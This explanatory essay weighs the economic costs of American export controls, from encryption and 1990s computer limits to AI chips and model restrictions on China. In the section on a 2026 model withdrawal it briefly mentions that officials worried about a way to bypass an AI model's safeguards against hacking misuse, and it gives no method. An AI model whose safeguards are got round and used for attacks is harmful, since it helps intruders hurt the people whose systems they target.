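### Why the economy loses less than exporters do

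Craig Elwell of the Congressional Research Service argued in *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs* (2000) that the economy loses only a fraction of the value of the sales that exporters lose to the controls.

Suppose a control stops a company from exporting 100 computers at $10,000 each, so it loses $1 million in sales. If the company or another employer uses the engineers, chips and factory space that would have made them to make other goods worth $850,000, the country is $150,000 poorer, which is 15 percent of the lost sales. The company may also have to cut its prices at home to sell more there. Its existing American customers then save as much as the company loses on sales to them, so the price cut itself makes the country no poorer.

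Exports also pay for imports, so Elwell included the loss to Americans who can buy fewer foreign goods. Economists call the resulting one-time drop in national income the static loss. Elwell had no direct measurement of it for export controls and borrowed fractions from studies of other trade policies:

| Type of policy | Economic loss or gain as a share of the change in exports |
|---|---|
| Broad policies involving many countries | Up to 35% |
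| One country's policies affecting fewer partners | 10–20% |
| American sanctions on a few small economies | About 5% |

For lost sales, Elwell used a 1995 study by the economist J. David Richardson, who estimated that controls might have reduced exports by $10 billion to $40 billion, and most probably by $21 billion to $27 billion. Elwell's estimate of the static loss therefore ranges from $500 million (5 percent of $10 billion) to $14 billion (35 percent of $40 billion). Even the top figure was about 0.2 percent of American national income in 1995.

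Elwell thought the most likely loss was $2 billion to $4 billion. He based this on fractions of 10 and 15 percent, although he had just written that the true fraction was probably near the middle of the range from 5 to 35 percent. At 20 percent, the likely loss would be roughly $4 billion to $5.5 billion.

Elwell and Finan disagreed mainly about what happens to workers and equipment after a lost sale. Elwell assumed that they are put to other productive use, while Finan's multiplier makes sense only if many of them stay idle. Finan's assumption may be closer to the truth in the first months after a company loses a contract, and Elwell's over several years. Under either assumption, the company may lose the whole sale and never get the customer back.

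Controls might also slow the economy's growth, which economists call a dynamic loss. Makers of advanced computers need large markets to spread the cost of research, and they learn by producing in volume, so a company that loses foreign customers may innovate less. If controls cut growth by a hundredth of a percentage point a year, national income would be about 0.2 percent lower after 20 years, which matches Elwell's highest estimate of the static loss, and the gap would keep widening.

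Nobody could detect such a small change in growth statistics, which often move by whole percentage points from year to year. Elwell noted that American output per person had grown by about 1.8 percent a year for 125 years, through many changes in trade policy. Economists also disagreed about whether trade affects long-run growth at all. The dynamic loss is therefore the least certain part of any estimate, and could be close to zero or larger than all the other costs combined.

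### Forecasts of lost encryption sales

In the 1990s opponents of the encryption controls gave much larger estimates for encryption alone. The National Research Council collected most of the estimates made before 1996, and the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, added another in April 1998.

| Who published or cited it | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, a trade body | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
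| Business Software Alliance, a trade body | Revenue "at risk" in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer companies | Encryption products in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Computer systems sold with them in 2000 | $30–60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute | Direct and indirect losses, 1998–2002 | $35–96 billion over five years |

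Thirteen large companies, including IBM and AT&T, sponsored the Computer Systems Policy Project's study, according to a newspaper item that DRG (1996) copied to a mailing list as *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*. The companies expected the United States to sell $200 billion of computer systems in 2000 and thought up to 30 percent of those sales were at risk. Encryption products made up about a tenth of the forecast loss. The rest was based on the assumption that customers who could not get strong encryption would buy their whole computer system from someone else.

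American exporters can lose the sale of a whole product because its encryption is weak, but it's hard to say how often this happens. Few people would reject a word processor for that reason, but a bank might reject an entire system. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market "to within a factor of more than 100". Its estimates ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year, for products sold purely for security, to many tens of billions, for everything that might include encryption.

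*White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports that the Economic Strategy Institute's main author, Erik Olbeter, called its study the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. The study included indirect losses, such as those of companies that avoided cheaper computer networks over security worries. The institute also estimated that a key escrow system would raise the maximum loss from $96 billion to $140 billion, or by about $9 billion a year. A news item in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) pointed out that the Congressional Budget Office had put the cost of key escrow to consumers at only $200 million to $2 billion a year.

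Most of the institute's total depended on fast growth in the market. The institute expected losses to increase every year, according to *Market Analysis*, a University of Texas web page. For 1999 alone, it forecast losses of $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion, as quoted in FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*. If the loss in 1998 was no larger than the loss forecast for 1999, about four-fifths of the five-year total had to come from 2000 to 2002.

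The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, so nobody can check those forecasts of what exporters would lose under them. A sudden rise in American sales after that date would have been some evidence that the controls had held sales back, but a slump in technology spending soon followed and would have hidden it. There was also no good record of earlier sales to compare with. NIST, the government's standards institute, reported in 2001 that there appeared to be no detailed studies of the companies supplying encryption software. It quoted the official 1995 market study's finding that the long-term market "defies any attempt to quantify".

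The controls certainly cost exporters some sales. The Software Publishers Association told the National Research Council about a company that lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES encryption to a foreign firm. An Estonian company, Cybernetica, advertised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions", according to a newspaper article reprinted in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002). The $160 million figure for known losses in 1993 probably understates actual losses, because firms often don't find out why they lost a customer. But the forecasts of tens of billions depend on assumptions about what customers would do, and nobody has documented losses on that scale.

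### How controls cost money when no rival gains

In 1998 American computer exporters told GAO that they had lost no sales to foreign rivals in Tier 3 countries such as China, India and Russia. The total cost could still have been large, because GAO was asking only about sales lost to rivals in those countries. Finan had found most of the damage in sales to Western countries.

The licensing system had also shrunk. Kuttner's *Industrial Policy in Reverse* put applications for individual licences at about 200,000 a year around 1990. According to Elwell, the Commerce Department was handling only 10,000 to 12,000 a year by the late 1990s. Estimates for 1985 are therefore a poor guide to what exporters were paying when GAO interviewed them.

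Under the older system, applications took an average of 54 days, although officials refused only 1 or 2 percent of them. If a computer's price halves every 18 months, it falls nearly 7 percent in 54 days, so the seller may have to offer a discount even if no competitor makes the same product.

Firms also had to pay people to comply with the rules, whether or not officials approved their sales. Kuttner describes a company that flew in engineers from around the world to discuss a manufacturing problem because it could not send the technical data abroad. IBM needed individual licences to ship computers to its own foreign research laboratories. Finan's estimate of $500 million for administration covered only routine work on licences, excluding cases difficult enough to involve a chief executive.

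Forgone sales are the hardest to count. The National Research Council described how an American company might lose a foreign contract that required strong encryption:

- The company does not bid, because it knows that it won't get a licence in time.
- It offers a product with 40-bit keys, and the customer rejects it.
- It bids and loses, but the customer does not explain why.
- The customer never invites an American company to bid.

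The rejected 40-bit offer is the only case with clear evidence that the controls affected the customer's choice. In the others, the customer might have preferred a foreign supplier for its price or service.

Some buyers said they avoided American parts because of the controls. A senior executive at the British computer maker ICL told Kuttner that the company had stopped buying chips from a long-standing American supplier because the rules made it "more trouble than it was worth". British Aerospace had a policy of avoiding American components when it could find others. These statements are good evidence that the problem existed, but Kuttner, who wanted looser controls, did not try to measure how common it was. European companies could also have had other reasons to favour local suppliers.

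### What firms' own records added

Finan had no better trade data, so he applied a loss rate from instruments to computers, aircraft parts and machine tools. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) used records of individual export transactions that include each product's classification under the control rules. They found that the controlled share of American exports doubled between 2010 and 2024.

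Basker and Kamal then examined the restrictions that the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014 during the conflict over Ukraine. The government imposed them in response to Russia's actions, not to anything American exporters had done, so they provide a natural experiment, an outside change that affects some firms much more than others. The affected firms became less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia, as the government intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

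The same firms' exports to other countries also fell. If the restrictions had only blocked certain sales, those exports should have held steady, or risen as the firms looked for new customers. One possible explanation is that an exporter spreads the cost of its sales and compliance staff over all its foreign business, so losing one market makes the others less profitable. Foreign customers might also have begun to doubt that American suppliers were reliable.

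Finan assumed that exporters also lost some sales of goods outside the licensing system, but he had to guess the rate. The main advantage of Basker and Kamal's better data was that they could observe firms losing business that the rule did not restrict. Surveys that cover only refused licences or blocked orders would miss that loss.

Other events of 2014 make the result harder to interpret. Russia responded with sanctions, and its economy suffered from falling oil prices. Crozet and Hinz (2016), in *Friendly Fire*, studied the export losses of the 37 countries in dispute with Russia, treating both sides' sanctions as parts of one crisis. American firms with many Russian customers may have struggled partly because of the wider crisis, especially if they also sold to neighbouring countries. Russia was also a small market for the United States, so large effects on some firms need not mean a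 large national cost.

Studies of more recent controls on China reach different results depending on what they measure. Crosignani, Silva and colleagues found that American suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value after such controls, and that their profitability and employment fell. A company's market value reflects investors' expectations about all its future profits, so this figure can't be compared with an annual loss like Finan's. Ito and Kucheryavyy looked at exports by product from 2017 to 2021 and found no evidence that controls had reduced American exports to China relative to exports to other countries. This may be because officials approved most licences, or because Chinese buyers stocked up in case the rules became stricter.

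Foreign competitors seem to have gained from some of the controls on China. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found that American controls on all exports of certain semiconductor products to China reduced American chip exports, and that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose.

None of these studies gives a national total to replace the 1987 figure. To calculate one, economists would still have to estimate what the affected workers and factories did instead.

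### Testing for lost innovation

In *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Andreas Schumacher looked for signs of a dynamic loss in the research spending of 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. He used what managers told investors to identify the companies affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei and those affected by the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each measure with that of unaffected companies.

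After the 2019 restrictions, research spending rose by about 30 percent in both groups. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others. Patent offices keep applications secret for 18 months, so Schumacher could not yet count patents for the later period. He found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation.

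The 2022 comparison can't settle the question because the affected companies were largely those that supplied the booming market for artificial intelligence, as Schumacher pointed out. If their research spending would have risen by 80 percent without the controls, an increase of 68 percent would mean the controls had slowed its growth. Governments were also promising large subsidies to chipmakers at the time. Schumacher chose his companies from a stock index as it stood in September 2024, so a company that had shrunk and dropped out of the index would be missing.

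The 2019 comparison is better evidence because the artificial intelligence boom had not yet separated the two groups so sharply. But two years is a short time to detect a loss of innovation. A chip company can fund research from past profits for a while, and the products it fails to develop may not be missed until much later.

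## The same questions put to controls on AI chips and models

The chip companies in Schumacher's study were adjusting to the largest American attempt since CoCom to keep computing power from a rival. On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for selling China the chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, as well as some of the equipment for making such chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials feared that China would use advanced models to design weapons, improve surveillance and overtake American military power.

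### How officials score a chip

The rule rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third counts as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It works half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only 64-bit arithmetic, would leave out most of what an AI chip does, because AI models work well with shorter, less precise numbers.

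### Chips built to fit under the limits

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, scored 4,992 and had exactly that link speed. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor and a slower link. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, scored about 15,800, and the company then made a version of it, the H800, with the same score. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

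In October 2023 officials dropped the link-speed test. Data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence. So did some slower chips with a high score for their size, because a buyer could combine many of them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400, and had 2.9 points per square millimetre, just under a limit of 3.2.

The H20's TPP was 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory was faster. A language model reads a large amount of stored data to produce each word, so memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can produce answers. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

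Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, passed the limit of 4,800 almost at once. It went on sale in October 2022 with a score of about 5,300. But training a large model takes thousands of chips working closely together, so a fast games card did not make the limit useless. The bigger problem was that Nvidia could redesign its chips faster than officials could rewrite the rule.

| Date | American decision | Effect on sales to China |
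|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence at 4,800 TPP with a 600-gigabyte link | Stops the A100 and H100; the A800 and H800 fit under the limit |
| October 2023 | Licence at 4,800 TPP, or less for dense chips | Stops the A800 and H800; the H20 fits under the limit |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | Stops the H20 |
| July–August 2025 | Officials agree to license the H20 | Nvidia will pay the government 15 percent of the revenue |
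| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP | Opens the way for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms on a large scale | Restricts renting as well as buying |

### Obsolescence or a bargain

Nvidia's H20 chip did not change between April and August 2025, so technical progress can't explain why officials stopped its sale and then allowed it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of essential industrial materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

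The next change went much further. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales, but they now consider each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 TPP and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

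Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Sales from other countries, and sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad, still face a presumption of refusal.

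The two limits closely match the chips the president had named. The MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Officials had done much the same in 2002, when they set the Mtops limit at the exact score of a popular Itanium server.

A rise from 4,800 to 21,000 in 39 months is equivalent to doubling every 18 months, compared with every 13 months for the old Mtops series. But the two figures have different legal meanings, because chips above 4,800 still need a licence and 21,000 is only the point at which officials expect to refuse one.

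A higher limit had some technical justification. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". Nvidia had moved on to chips about two and a half times as fast as the H100. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was making the Ascend 910C, which has about 76% of the H100's performance, or a TPP of roughly 12,000, well above the old limit. China therefore had a substitute, but Huawei could not make enough 910Cs to meet the usual test of foreign availability.

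The payments are harder to explain as an update to an old threshold. On 14 January the president also imposed a 25 percent import duty on a similar set of chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so the testing requirement brings chips bound for China into the United States, where the government can collect the duty. Charging for a sale serves no security purpose, whether the chip is harmless or still dangerous, because the fee doesn't make it any safer. The higher limit is therefore weak evidence that the old one had stopped working.

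### The sales that followed

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was also restricting the trade. In August it let the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s under Chinese import licences. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the companies had to keep most of the chips outside the mainland.

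In November Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, although it still had American approval. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the latest quarter and left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips.

The older cost estimates mostly missed this kind of loss. Nvidia lost sales while the controls were strict, and it did not recover the market when they loosened, because Chinese companies had turned to domestic chips and their government wanted them to keep using them. The 2022 rule helped create demand for domestic chips, but the Chinese government had wanted its own chip industry for years, so American policy did not cause all of the loss.

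Companies that sold nothing dangerous also bore costs. In comments on the 2022 rule, one told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the rule affected tens of millions of components, software items and technologies that each needed some kind of analysis. Another warned that small firms would "over-comply" by giving up legitimate trade, as many had under the 2007 China Rule. The Bureau simplified the scoring but defended its refusal to give six months' notice, saying Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile.

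The controls now affect customers in other countries too. A Chinese firm can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in Malaysia. A new rule began to restrict this on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count as one. Counting total capacity in this way partly addresses the weakness that clusters exposed in the computer controls around 2000.

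The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The main changes that Morrison Foerster lists do not alter the January policy, so Nvidia can still apply to sell H200s to China itself.

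### China's shortage of computing power

One of the best-documented Chinese sites is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips would have been available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use.

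Horinger is estimated to have about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity, equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s. Even the top of the Horinger range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

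Huawei's sales suggest that China's total computing power is limited too, not just Horinger's. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, well short of Colossus 2.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic, arguing that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If Huawei already produces a twenty-fifth as much, a hundredfold increase would bring it to four times Nvidia's present output. Nvidia's output would have to grow more than eightfold for Huawei to remain below half.

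High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, is a major constraint on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's gap with Nvidia in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. By then the speed of each chip will hold Huawei back more than memory will. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

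Estimates for the two countries as a whole are less extreme, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. Dan Wang estimates in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

The controls probably caused a larger share of this gap than CoCom did of the Soviet lag in ordinary computing. Chinese companies had the money to buy Nvidia's chips, and they ordered them in quantity whenever Nvidia found a version it could legally sell them. There are also signs of unmet demand in Huawei's decision in September 2026 to shelve plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not satisfy customers at home, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. But American companies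 also earn more from AI and invest more in it, so some gap would exist without the controls. Beijing's own import licences have also caused part of the shortage since August 2026 at the latest.

### A shorter lag in models

Wang puts the leading American laboratories' models only six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals'. This is one observer's estimate, and the lag varies with the task, but it is far shorter than a seven-to-one gap in computing might suggest.

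Improvements in method help to explain the difference. Suppose that American laboratories have *c* times as much computing power, and that better methods divide the computing needed for a given result by *f* each year. A Chinese laboratory could then match an American result after this delay:

months = 12 × log *c* ÷ log *f*

With *c* at 7 and *f* at 10, the delay is about ten months. This assumes that both sides learn new methods at the same time and devote the same share of their computers to the work. Under those assumptions, a country could stay far behind in computing and still repeat each advance within a year.

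Computing power also matters after a laboratory has trained its model, because a country with nine times as many chips can run roughly nine times as many copies of a similar model. Parrack argues that this increasingly means more automated researchers, more experiments at once and more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. The lag in models therefore understates the American advantage. Neither measure shows what the Chinese military does with AI, though that was the main reason for the controls.

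DeepSeek's experience suggests that Chinese chips could not easily replace Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still did most of its work for users on Western hardware. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models for users, and that developers are beginning to train models on them too.

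The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, the chip shortage limits the number of large models China can train more than its ability to train one.

Some observers think the shortage helped Chinese developers in the long run. Hugging Face links it to models that need less computing power and to faster adoption of domestic chips. As with the rise in patents after the China Rule, the controls may not have caused these changes, since Chinese companies already had good reasons to cut costs and build their own chips.

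### A model withdrawn overnight

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models. On 12 June it ordered the American company Anthropic to stop giving foreigners, including those inside the United States, access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models completely late that day (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). It said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

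The department did not publish its order. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly reversed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of 26 June, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. In return, the company had promised to work with the government on standards and on how it released the models. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short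 list of government-approved partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described this as the start of government control over the release of advanced models.

The letter did not restore general access to either model, but by November 2026 Anthropic was selling a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. The November chip rule also formally abolished a general licence requirement for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The previous administration had issued that requirement in January 2025, and the current one had declined to enforce it. The government can still restrict a particular company by letter, as it did in June.

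Encryption exporters had faced many of the same problems. Like Netscape with its free browser, Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, and Americans lost access to a service that the order allowed them to use. The secrecy order George Davida received in 1978 also came without a reason.

But Anthropic could withdraw Fable and Mythos from every customer in an evening, because the models ran on computers it controlled. No order to Philip Zimmermann could have removed PGP from other people's computers after it spread over the internet in 1991. In this respect, Fable and Mythos were more like the large machines that Western engineers had watched over in Moscow than like an encryption program.

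Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can copy and run the model, and no government can recall it. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. If Chinese laboratories are six to nine months behind American ones and publish what they make, withholding an American model from foreign users delays their access to a comparable one by roughly that long. Users of a hosted model can copy its answers without seeing its weights, and a rival can shorten the delay by training its own model on those answers.

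### Is China like the Soviet Union?

Supporters of the chip controls can point to an unusually narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips designed in the United States, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. By contrast, the servers that defeated the limits of the 1990s came from many manufacturers and reached customers through dealers. A single AI chip is easy to smuggle, but a site like Horinger needs tens of thousands of them and is visible in satellite images.

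Demand for computing also favours the controls more than it did in the 1990s. Goodman and colleagues expected ordinary machines to be powerful enough for most military tasks within a few years. The computing power needed to run AI models, however, grows with the number of users and automated workers. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's shortage will therefore get worse over time. It estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. At the price assumed earlier, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would have supplied about 3 percent of those chips.

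The main argument on the other side is that China can use the technology it gets. Soviet institutes often could not keep their computers running, but China has no comparable difficulty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that capacity at the site grew from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, all of it from Huawei's own chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese firms are absorbing banned technologies and improving on them, and cites Huawei, which built its own phone operating system after losing American suppliers.

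That skill makes the controls easier to overcome, but it also means that China loses more from each chip they keep out than a Soviet office lost when it didn't receive a computer it would have left idle.

Allied agreement is weaker than it was under CoCom. Russia has used its membership of Wassenaar to obstruct updates to the common lists, so the United States has had to negotiate separately with countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that America's partners in Europe and East Asia have more to lose from reduced trade with China, and feel less threatened by it than they did by the Soviet Union. Washington's own policy reversals can't help, because a Dutch minister asked to give up sales has reason to wonder whether American officials will trade away the same restriction in their next negotiation with Beijing.

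China can also retaliate in a way that the Soviet Union never could. It supplies materials that American factories depend on, and by Lutnick's account it used that dependence to regain access to Nvidia's chips in 2025. CoCom's members argued for decades about how much trade to give up, but the Soviet Union had little that they could not buy elsewhere.
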